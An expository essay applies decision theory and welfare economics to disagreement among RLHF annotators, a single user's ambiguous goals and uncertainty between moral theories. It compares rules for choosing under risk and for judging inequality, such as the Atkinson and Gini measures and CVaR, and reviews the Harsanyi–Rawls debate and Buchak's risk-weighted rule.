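# Uncertainty about whose judgment or goal counts: treating it as risk or as inequality

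## Three cases in which it is unclear whose judgment counts

When several people or principles evaluate the same option and disagree, the option has a spread of scores. Whoever has to choose can treat that spread as a risk, assuming that one score is right but nobody knows which, so picking the option is a gamble. Or they can treat it as an inequality, where every score belongs to somebody and picking the option leaves some people worse off than others. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far these two treatments coincide. The economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from the theory of rational choice under risk, and in 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that this leaves out the fairness of giving people an equal chance. Companies that train language models on human judgments now face a version of the same problem, because the people who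 supply the judgments disagree.

Suppose ten sources score two answers, P and Q, from 0 to 10. All ten give P a 6. Eight give Q a 9, and the other two give it a 0. P averages 6 and Q averages 7.2, so anyone who goes by the average picks Q. A cautious chooser may still pick P because of the two zeros.

The ten sources could be ten annotators whom developers pay to judge a language model's answers. They could also be ten goals that a single user might have, or ten moral theories that someone finds equally credible. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether anyone ends up with the 0.

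### Terms from decision theory and welfare economics

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, or how much reason there is to bring it about. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the idea with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better.

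Jill's choice doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the average alone settles it. Between P and Q, Q has the better average despite its bad scores, so preferring P requires some further aversion to the spread. Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, such as $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Inequality aversion means preferring an equal distribution among people to an unequal one with the same average.

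Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, asked visitors in New York City parks to choose how to award prizes to a class of 100 students. They could give $1,000 gift cards to each of seven students drawn at random or a $70 card to everyone. Both options total $7,000, and 44 of 72 people chose the equal cards. When the amounts were a hundred times smaller, $10 each for seven students or 70 cents for everyone, only 26 of 72 chose the equal option. Inequality aversion appears to depend on the amount at stake, so a single number for how averse people are may not apply to larger or smaller amounts.

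The $1,000 cards also show the difference between judging a distribution ex ante and ex post. Ex ante, the students are equal because each has the same prospects before the draw, a 7% chance of a card. Ex post, they are unequal because after the draw seven have $1,000 and ninety-three have nothing.

The veil of ignorance is the imagined position of someone who chooses for a society without knowing which member they will be. Michaelson points out that, behind the veil, a 2% poverty rate becomes a 2% chance of living in poverty oneself, so a fact about inequality becomes a fact about risk. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this device but disagreed about how cautious the chooser should be.

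### Ten annotators

Developers rely on annotators because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down rules for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, often a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score for each answer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the probabilities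 depend only on differences between scores, adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged.

The developers then train the language model, using the reward model's scores in place of the annotators' judgments. A model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a prompt. Training shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. It maximises the average of r(x, y) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the new policy, π_ref the old one, KL a measure of the distance between them, and τ the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training may favour answers that score highly because of errors in the reward model rather than because they are better.

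So each answer gets one score even when annotators disagree about it, and they often do. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for these conflicts, because the members of each group agreed with each other.

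The ten scores in the example contain more information than developers usually collect. If the ten annotators only compared P with Q, eight would vote for Q and two for P, which corresponds to a lead of ln 4, or about 1.4, for Q. The votes would be the same if the two dissenters had thought Q worth a 5.

No annotator literally receives the 0, because the answer they judge was never meant for them. Whether their 0 stands for somebody else's loss depends on why the developers asked them, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three possible reasons. First, annotators may be there to extend the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to settle, and then a 0 that the designers reject is a mistake. Second, they may supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer is true, the two zeros are votes on a question that has one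 correct reply, and the spread looks like a risk. Third, annotators may have authority as representatives of the population, somewhat like a small legislature. The two zeros then stand for about a fifth of the public, and if the public uses the model, real people get an answer that they consider worthless.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction. Standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. But when people hold different values, fitting one score to their judgments amounts to a collective decision about whose preferences prevail, even though the votes look the same as they would if the disagreements were noise.

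### One user with ten possible goals

In the second case, one person makes a request that leaves something out. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, use the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings need different database queries. Language models often commit to one reading without mentioning the other. Misreading a request can have worse consequences than a wrong list of films. In the October 2025 version of its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files.

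Here the user may well receive the 0. If the ten goals are equally likely, answer Q gives the user an eight-in-ten chance of a 9 and a two-in-ten chance of a 0. Nobody else gets the 9 when the user gets the 0, because the other nine goals are only guesses about what this user wants.

Since a fact about the user settles which goal is right, the assistant can ask. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) build a training method on asking such questions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Their example is a request for an image of a family having breakfast. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is worth more than one about the food. They define the value of a question as the expected utility of the best response after hearing the reply, minus the expected utility of the best response now. In the case of P and Q, an assistant that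 learns the goal can give Q in the eight cases where it fits and P in the other two. This raises the average from 7.2 to 8.4, so the question is worth 1.2 points, less whatever trouble it causes the user.

The case changes somewhat if many people send the same words. Suppose a thousand users do, with goals in the same proportions, and the assistant always answers Q. About two hundred of them get the 0. Each user faced a risk, but the developer who set the policy has distributed outcomes unequally among them.

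### Ten moral theories

In the third case, someone divides their confidence equally among ten moral theories. The scores now measure choiceworthiness, or how worth choosing an option is under a given theory. Q scores high under eight of the theories and at the bottom of the scale under the other two.

A theory has no welfare, so acting against it does not harm it, though the act may harm others. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent can do something that slightly benefits a human being but massively harms members of some animal species, and the agent has 49% confidence that these animals have moral standing. The animals suffer the harm whichever theory is true, but the agent does not know whether, or how much, it counts morally. The act's low score under the theory that the animals have moral standing therefore measures how badly the agent will have acted if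 that theory is right, not an additional loss to anyone. Some philosophers speak of giving each theory an equal say, as if theories were parties with claims of their own, but that is a proposal about how to decide and needs a defence.

Someone who picks P in all three cases because of the two zeros is equally cautious in each, but the same justification may not fit all three. If the annotators represent the public, this person could tell them that a minority should not bear all the harm of an answer that suits the majority. That reason makes little sense for the single user, who is only one person and might prefer to take the gamble. The user could instead be told that a certain 6 is safer than a likely 9. It is unclear whether this second reason is also good enough for the public, and whether either reason applies to moral theories.

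### Whether the scores can be added

An average of ten scores is meaningful only if a point from one source is worth as much as a point from another, and there is reason to doubt this for real raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A 1 from someone who often gives extreme scores may mean less than a 1 from someone who rarely does.

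The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of units between persons (is this person's gain larger than that person's loss?) from comparisons of levels (is this person worse off than that one?). Adding up welfare requires common units. In moving from P to Q, eight people gain 3 points each and two lose 6 each, so the gains total 24 points and the losses 12. But if a point represents more than twice as much welfare for the two losers as for the others, total welfare is higher in P.

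Maximin, the rule that ranks options by how the worst-off person fares, requires comparable levels instead. It picks P, because the two dissenters score 0 under Q. But suppose the dissenters are harsh graders, and all their scores should be 10 points higher. Their scores become 16 for P and 10 for Q. The lowest score overall is then 6 under P and 9 under Q, so maximin picks Q. The sum still favours Q by 12 points.

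Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that comparisons of welfare between persons are meaningless, whether they compare levels or units. His impossibility theorem shows that without such comparisons, no rule for combining individual rankings of more than two options meets a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Some rules, including maximin and the utilitarian sum, do meet the conditions once comparisons of levels or units are allowed. These comparisons are harder to defend if welfare consists of private feelings than if it consists of resources or other things that an outsider can observe.

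With a single user, there is no need to compare people, but someone still has to judge how bad it is to miss one goal compared with another. M R and colleagues do this by weighting every detail of the request by its importance. With moral theories, there is no person whose welfare could serve as the common measure, and philosophers dispute whether the theories share any common scale.

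## The mathematics that risk and inequality share

We assume from here on that the ten scores share a scale. Anyone who prefers P then needs a rule that penalizes Q for the spread of its scores. Economists developed such rules separately for gambles and for incomes. In 1970, in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Anthony Atkinson asked when one income distribution is more unequal than another, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one gamble is riskier than another.

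Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, strip both papers of their economic interpretation and find the same formula in each. An option has the value

W = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …,

where each x is a score that the option may receive and U is a function that turns scores into values. If the option is a gamble, p is the probability of a score and W is the expected utility. If it is a distribution, p is the share of people who have that score and W is a measure of social welfare. Either way, W for Q is 0.8 × U(9) + 0.2 × U(0).

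Aversion to the spread comes from the shape of U. A function is concave if each further point adds no more value than the point before it. The square root is concave. Going from 0 to 4.5 adds about 2.12, and going from 4.5 to 9 adds about 0.88.

### Spreads and transfers

Six people score a new option, R, at 9, and four score it at 4.5. Its average is 7.2, the same as Q's. Q becomes R if two of the people with a 9 each give 4.5 points to one of the two people with a 0. Economists call each of these a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which goes from a richer person to a poorer one and is no larger than the gap between them.

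R can also be treated as a gamble with a 40% chance of 4.5. If half of that probability moves up to 9 and the other half moves down to 0, the gamble becomes Q. Rothschild and Stiglitz call this change a mean-preserving spread, because it shifts probability from the middle to the extremes without changing the average. A mean-preserving spread is a Pigou–Dalton transfer in reverse, from poorer to richer. They also describe added risk as noise. Whoever draws 4.5 in R could instead receive a coin toss for 9 or 0, which is worth 4.5 on average, and this replacement also turns R into Q.

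Every concave function U has at least as high an average under R as under Q, because U(4.5) is at least ½U(9) + ½U(0). For the square root, the two sides are 2.12 and 1.5. Conversely, if every concave function has at least as high an average under one distribution as under another, then a series of mean-preserving spreads leads from the first to the second.

Rothschild and Stiglitz prove this using shortfalls. A score's shortfall is how far it falls below a line drawn at any score z, and is zero for scores above the line. The negative of this shortfall, −max(z − x, 0), is a concave function of x. If all concave functions give the same ranking, the preferred distribution's average shortfall must therefore be no larger than the other's, wherever the line is. Rothschild and Stiglitz then show that when this condition holds for every z, one can construct the spreads, exactly if there are finitely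 many possible scores and as closely as desired otherwise. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gives a more direct construction for simple lotteries. The average shortfall can be read as the amount by which a gamble is expected to miss a target, or as the average gap between people's incomes and a poverty line. With the line at 6, it is 1.2 for Q and 0.6 for R.

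Atkinson connected the same condition to the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of the total goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. The poorest 20% have nothing under Q and 12.5% of the points under R, and the curves coincide from the poorest 40% upwards. When two distributions have the same average, the average value of any concave function is at least as high under the one whose Lorenz curve is nowhere lower.

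When the averages differ, economists multiply each Lorenz curve by the average of its distribution to get a generalised Lorenz curve. If one option's generalised curve is nowhere lower than another's, that option has at least as high a value under every increasing concave function. Risk theorists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance, and inequality theorists call it generalised Lorenz dominance.

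Neither P nor Q dominates the other. The two lowest scores total 12 under P and 0 under Q, the six lowest total 36 under both, and all ten total 60 under P and 72 under Q, so the curves cross. Two people who are both averse to risk can therefore disagree. A linear function, which counts as concave, ranks Q higher, while the square root ranks P higher. Curves can also cross when two distributions have equal averages, and Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that this makes their ordering only partial.

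Variance ranks any two options with the same average, but the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one option receives a 0 and nine 5s, and another receives five 2.5s and five 6.5s. Both average 4.5, and the variance is 2.25 for the first and 4 for the second. A risk-averse person who values each score at its square root would still prefer the second, because its average square root is 2.07, compared with 2.01 for the first. This is a reason to be careful with methods that subtract a variance penalty from reward scores.

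### Measures that come in pairs

Dominance doesn't settle the choice between P and Q, so the chooser has to pick a particular function. With the square root, Q has an average value of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is the square root of 5.76. If Q is read as a gamble, 5.76 is its certainty equivalent, the sure score that would be exactly as good. If it is read as a distribution, 5.76 is its equally distributed equivalent, the score that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. P is worth 6 on either reading, so P is better.

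Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 minus the ratio of the equally distributed equivalent to the average. For Q it is 1 − 5.76/7.2 = 0.2. By this function's standard, losing a fifth of the points would leave people no worse off overall if they shared the rest equally. Someone who used the same function to evaluate Q as a gamble would give up a fifth of the expected score to avoid the risk.

The square root belongs to a family with one parameter, ε. For ε other than 1, the equivalent is the average of x^(1−ε), raised to the power 1/(1−ε), and ε = 0.5 gives the square root. Applied to gambles, this is constant relative risk aversion, which means a person is equally averse to risking a given percentage of their wealth at every level of wealth. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains ε through Atkinson's image of a leaky bucket, which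 loses some of the money transferred from a richer person to a poorer one. If the richer person has twice the poorer person's income, taking a dollar from them is worthwhile at ε = 1 if at least 50 cents arrive, and at ε = 0.2 if at least about 87 cents arrive.

P beats Q once ε exceeds about 0.45. When ε is 1 or more, the family has the awkward feature that a single 0 makes an option worth 0, even if its other scores are a million 9s. The results also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 points to every score switches the square-root rule's choice from P to Q, because the rule then values P at 16 and Q at 16.97.

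The Kolm–Pollak family avoids that problem. Its equivalent is −(1/κ) ln(average of e^(−κx)), where κ sets the degree of aversion. With κ = 0.2, Q is worth 5.51, and adding 10 points to every score makes it 15.51, still less than P's 16. The corresponding attitude to gambles is constant absolute risk aversion, in which a person's dislike of risking a given number of dollars does not vary with wealth. As *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) explains, multiplying all incomes by a number multiplies the Atkinson equivalent by that number, while adding an amount to all incomes adds that amount to the Kolm–Pollak equivalent. But the Kolm–Pollak ranking can depend on the unit. If the annotators had scored from 0 to 1 and κ stayed at 0.2, P would be worth 0.6 and Q 0.71, so Q would rank higher. Entropic penalties on reward scores use the same formula, so they have the same dependence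 on the unit.

Another approach leaves the scores as they are and gives more weight to the worse ones. With ten people, the weights behind the familiar Gini index are 1% for the best score, 3% for the next, and so on up to 19% for the worst. Under Q the two zeros take 36% of the weight and the eight 9s take 64%, which gives 0.64 × 9 = 5.76. The result is also what one would expect from drawing two of the ten scores at random, with replacement, and keeping the lower one, since both draws are a 9 with probability 0.8 × 0.8. (The square root gives the same number only because Q's low scores are exactly 0.)

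Generalised Gini rules use other weights that rise towards the bottom of the ranking. Gajdos and Weymark point out that the same weighted sum is a certainty equivalent in Menahem Yaari's theory of choice under risk, a form of rank-dependent utility. Changing the scale's zero point or unit does not change which option such a rule picks.

When the parameter in a one-parameter version of the Gini is a whole number, the measure corresponds to keeping the lowest of several draws. With three draws, Q is worth 4.61. *On Iterated Lorenz Curves with Applications* (2024) interprets this parameter as an investor's risk aversion, where a value of 1 means the investor is risk-neutral. According to *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* (2013), the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki had already built a risk measure from the Gini mean difference, which had previously been used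 mainly for inequality.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst fraction of the scores. The worst half of Q is two 0s and three 9s, with an average of 5.4, so P wins again. But the worst 60% average 6 under both options, so any smaller fraction favours P and any larger one favours Q. The generalised Lorenz curves cross at that 60% point. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Submodular Risk Measures*, classify CVaR, which they call Expected Shortfall, as a distortion risk measure, which weights outcomes by rank. When CVaR averages the worst half, the five worst scores have a weight of 20% each and the others have none.

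Applied to people, CVaR gives priority to the worst-off group. *Measuring economic inequality and risk* (Greselin and Zitikis, 2015) uses the average income of the poorest fraction to define several indices of inequality. It expresses the Gini index as the expected percentage by which that average falls short of the overall average, when the fraction is random and larger fractions are more likely. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies CVaR to the losses of subgroups and defines it through an opponent who may reweight them within a limit. When CVaR averages the worst half, the opponent can at most double any subgroup's original weight. Doubling the weight of Q's two zeros to 40% leaves 60% for the 9s, so the weighted average is again 5.4.

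As the fraction shrinks, CVaR approaches the minimum, which is 0 for Q. The other families also approach the minimum as aversion grows. Choosing by the minimum means assuming the worst when the options are gambles and applying maximin when they are distributions.

| Rule | As an attitude to risk | As an attitude to inequality | Value of Q (P is always 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Risk neutrality | Concern only for the total | 7.2 |
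| Square root (ε = 0.5) | Constant relative risk aversion | Atkinson index | 5.76 |
| Exponential (κ = 0.2) | Constant absolute risk aversion | Kolm–Pollak index | 5.51 |
| Gini weights | Rank-dependent utility | Generalised Gini | 5.76 |
| Average of the worst half | CVaR | Priority to the worst-off group | 5.4 |
| Minimum | Worst-case rule | Maximin | 0 |

Experiments are needed to tell whether real people obey these rules, or even respect dominance. *Risk and Inequality Perceptions* raises the possibility that people judge risk and inequality on quite different premises.

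### Money or utility

The formula doesn't specify what x measures. Suppose the scores are incomes and someone takes their square roots. They may believe that an extra dollar benefits the rich less than the poor and want the largest total benefit, or they may think that inequality is bad in itself. Both beliefs lead to the same function and the same index of 0.2.

Economists have interpreted U in both ways. Hugh Dalton, who proposed in 1920 that an inequality measure should state its values openly, interpreted it as utility. As Sattinger (2019) describes it, Dalton's index is 1 minus the ratio of average utility to the utility of the average income. For Q this gives 1 − 2.4/2.68, or about 0.11. If U is √x + 1, the index falls to about 0.08, although adding 1 does not change how distributions rank. Atkinson's index stays at 0.2 because it compares incomes rather than utilities. Atkinson did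 not require U to be anyone's utility, and Creedy treats it as the value judgement of an independent judge.

The ambiguity disappears if x is already well-being. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, imagine a policymaker who can give two people 400 units of well-being each, or give 900 units to one of them, chosen at random, and none to the other. A policymaker who chooses 400 each cannot justify the choice by the diminishing benefit of money, because the units already measure benefit. The policymaker must believe that equality matters in its own right, or that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

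### Counting risk aversion twice

A related problem arises if the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from a person's preferences between gambles. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, a person who finds $36 as good as a 60% chance of $100 has a utility of 0.6 for $36. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the preferences determine these numbers only up to the choice of zero point and unit, so U and aU + b represent the preferences equally well for any positive a.

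The utilities therefore already reflect the person's risk aversion. Suppose this person's utility is always √x/10, where x is the amount in dollars. A coin toss for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5, which is also the utility of $25. If a cautious adviser takes the square root of each utility before averaging, the toss has an equivalent utility of only 0.25, which corresponds to $6.25. Because the adviser counts the same risk aversion twice, the adviser would choose a sure $10 over the toss, although the person would prefer the toss.

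If the scores of P and Q are one user's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, then this user prefers Q, since 7.2 is more than 6. An assistant that gives P out of caution overrides the user's own attitude to risk. This objection is weaker with ten people, because none of them has chosen between the ten scores as a gamble, so a concave function need not contradict anyone's preferences. But people's dislike of risk cannot justify the concave function, because their utilities already include that dislike. The justification has to come from a view about fairness between people.

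Such utilities may not even measure well-being. Two people may benefit equally from every dollar but differ in how much they dislike gambling, and then their utilities differ for a reason unrelated to benefit. The economist Amartya Sen raised a technical objection of this kind against Harsanyi, who had added up these utilities and called the result utilitarian.

### Who holds which place

All the measures in the table ignore who gets which outcome. Gajdos and Weymark note that the 1970 criteria treat two income distributions as equivalent if people swap incomes, or if the population is copied several times over. This is reasonable for a single decision, but across several decisions it can hide whether the same people keep losing. Suppose ten people face two decisions, and each time eight get a 9 and two get a 0. The Gini index is 0.2 for each decision regardless of who loses, so we need a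 record of who got what to tell whether the same two people lost both times. If they did, the index for everyone's combined scores is also 0.2. If two different people lost the second time, it falls to 0.15.

A gamble has no such record, because its outcomes do not belong to different people. The transfer that turns Q into R is therefore insurance when made between outcomes, and a person buys it for their own sake, while the same transfer between people is redistribution, which the eight who have a 9 may oppose.

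When people share a risk, it matters whether one measures the total or each person's share. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) considers a regulator who tosses a fair coin to decide which of two participants bears the larger of two losses and which bears the smaller. The total loss is the same whichever way the coin lands, so a measure applied to the total does not change. But each participant now faces a gamble, and the sum of their individual risk measures can rise. The paper calls this increase the fairness premium.

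## Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being each member of society, would choose the society with the highest average utility, and that this society is also morally the best. If he is right, people can work out how much inequality to accept by asking how much risk it is rational to take.

### The impartial observer

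Harsanyi sketched the argument in a few lines in 1953, as Mongin and Pivato note, and restated it in 1955. (His aggregation theorem, also from 1955, reaches a sum of utilities without any veil.) His impartial observer faces two kinds of chance. An imaginary identity lottery decides which person the observer will be, and a real outcome lottery decides what happens once society has adopted a policy. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, write the observer's evaluation as

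V(z, ℓ) = Σ zᵢUᵢ(ℓ).

In this formula, ℓ is the outcome lottery, which lists the states a policy may lead to and their probabilities. The identity lottery z gives the observer a probability zᵢ of being person i, and Uᵢ(ℓ) is that person's own expected utility from ℓ. The observer multiplies each person's expected utility by the probability of being that person and adds up the results to get V. Harsanyi made these probabilities equal, so with n people every zᵢ is 1/n and V is the average of their expected utilities.

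Suppose a village of three people can build a dam that has a 90% chance of holding. If it holds, their utilities are 10, 8 and 3, and if it fails they are 0, 0 and 3. The expected utilities are 9, 7.2 and 3, which average 6.4. Without the dam, each villager's utility is 6. The observer prefers the dam, although the third villager is certain to be worse off with it.

The formula assumes that each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, that the observer's do too, and that the observer adopts the preferences of whoever they turn out to be. An observer who knew they would be the third villager would therefore rank every policy as that villager does. The observer's utilities for being the third villager then match the villager's own except in their zero point and unit. To set these for each villager, the observer has to compare lives, for example by judging whether it is better to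 be the first villager after a flood or the third villager with the dam standing. Once all the lives are on one scale, the value of being a random villager is its expected utility, as with any other gamble.

Harsanyi admitted that his axioms do not force all observers to make the same comparisons, but he claimed that observers would agree if they knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture. He also did not think he needed a separate postulate of equality. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a 1955 passage in which he derives the average directly from the equal probability of being in anyone's place.

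Grant and colleagues criticise how this observer treats people with different attitudes to risk. In their example, two people want the same indivisible good, and the observer thinks having it would be equally good for either of them and lacking it equally bad. One of them is comfortable with a coin toss for the good and the other dreads it. An observer might prefer to face the toss as the person who is comfortable with it, but Harsanyi's observer is indifferent, because each person has a half chance of getting the good.

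Harsanyi applied the independence axiom to identity lotteries and outcome lotteries together, so his observer treats an imaginary chance of being someone as interchangeable with a real chance of getting something. Grant and colleagues instead require the observer to obey the axiom for identity lotteries and each individual to obey it for outcome lotteries. The observer's value becomes Σ zᵢφᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ)), where φᵢ is an increasing function that converts person i's utility into the observer's assessment of how well off that person is. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which every φᵢ is a straight line. If the functions are curved, the observer can care who bears a risk and can value a fair lottery for its own sake.

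### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism, because they saw no reason to assume that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare. In an example where the two differ, each dose of a medicine adds one unit of welfare for either of two patients. One patient is neutral about risk and has a utility equal to the number of doses. The other is cautious and has a utility of ten times the square root of the number of doses. Both scales run from 0 for no doses to 100 for a hundred doses. If the patients share 100 doses equally, their utilities are 50 and 70.7, for a total of 120.7. If a doctor gives 72 doses to the neutral patient and 25 to the cautious one and throws 3 away, their utilities are 72 and 50, for a total of 122. Harsanyi's observer would prefer the second allocation, despite the three wasted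 doses, only because the patients differ in their attitudes to risk.

One reply is that choices between gambles do reveal how much people want things. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) imagine someone who likes bananas best, then strawberries, then coconuts. If this person would give up a strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, they seem to like bananas much more than strawberries. But someone who enjoys gambling might make the same choice.

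In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves rejects the assumption that welfare has a numerical scale of its own. She tentatively argues that before the 1940s, words such as "well-being" and "happiness" did not refer to any one such scale. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but the words did not fix how much better. Harsanyi was therefore free to fix the scale using gambles and then ask whether utilitarianism, stated on that scale, is true. On this view, saying that each dose adds one unit of welfare means nothing until someone explains how to measure welfare.

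If Greaves is right, Harsanyi did not confuse two quantities, but his conclusion has less force against people who care about equality. They can accept that the doctor who throws away three doses maximises "welfare" in Harsanyi's sense and still object to the waste, or to the smaller share that the cautious patient gets.

### Rawls and the worst position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the choosers less information. They do not know their class, their talents or their aims in life, and they cannot assign a probability to occupying any social position, so they have no average to maximise. They compare shares of what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the bases of self-respect, rather than utilities. Rawls held that they would use maximin and so adopt the difference principle, which allows better-off people further advantages only if these also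 help the worst off. The principle applies only after everyone has adequate basic liberties.

Rawls had other reasons for maximin besides the missing probabilities. He thought it suitable when people can guarantee themselves something good enough that they care little about getting more, and when the other options could leave them far below that level. He also asked how a society's arrangements could be justified to its poorest members. Utilitarianism may require them to accept less so that people who already have more can gain even more, and Rawls thought this was too much to ask of them.

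In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always followed it would turn down a wonderful job in another city if taking it required a flight, because the flight might crash and maximin ignores how unlikely that is.

A follower of Rawls can answer that the traveller's situation does not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Airlines publish accident statistics, and a person who stays at home may give up a great deal. But a similar problem arises for distributions. Suppose option P gives each of ten people a 6, while another option gives one of them a 5.9 and the rest a 9. Maximin selects P, although the other option averages 8.69. Rawls's second condition could justify this if 6 were already enough and anything above it hardly mattered. That may be plausible if the numbers are incomes, but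 if they already measure how good each person's life is, an extra 3 points cannot be nearly worthless.

Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about the equal probabilities. Harsanyi used them to give everyone's interests the same weight, not as an estimate, since nobody actually becomes a random member of society. Someone can therefore accept them as a requirement of fairness even if Rawls is right that people behind the veil have no evidence about where they will end up, though that person must still decide how cautious to be.

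### Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of others

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Harsanyi's equal chances and his common scale of utility but replaces expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility. This rule starts with the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure of getting at least, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight:

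REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The utilities are ordered from worst (u₁) to best. Each p is the probability of getting at least the corresponding utility, and the risk function r turns it into a weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance has a weight of 0.64, and one with a 1% chance has 0.0001.

Buchak gives the example of a person with a dull but stable job, worth 4, who could join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. So the person is sure of at least 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. The expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4. If the person instead weights each chance p by r(p) = p², the start-up is worth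 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and the person should stay. Someone who likes risk and uses the square root of p would value the start-up at 4.88.

The theory keeps caution separate from utility, so a chooser can be cautious without counting the same risk aversion twice, unlike the adviser who took the square root of each utility. Buchak argues that knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are does not settle how to combine them, so expected utility need not be the only rational rule. She still thinks caution can be unreasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but gives the worst case too much importance.

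For distributions, Buchak replaces probabilities with shares of the population. Q gives everyone at least 0 and the top 80% of people 9 points more, so with r(p) = p² its value is 0.64 × 9 = 5.76. The Gini weights gave the same value, because squaring the shares is another way of writing those weights. P is still worth 6, so it is better.

So far this is only an analogy between two formulas. To connect them, Buchak considers how people should take risks for someone else. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you don't know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. If the two injuries are equally likely, you could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself. But Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him if you don't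 know how he feels about risk. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be fine.

She concludes that people choosing for someone else should follow that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She thinks uncertainty about tastes is different. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance may choose chocolate because most people prefer it. But most people's willingness to risk the heat does not justify imposing that risk on a person who might belong to the cautious minority.

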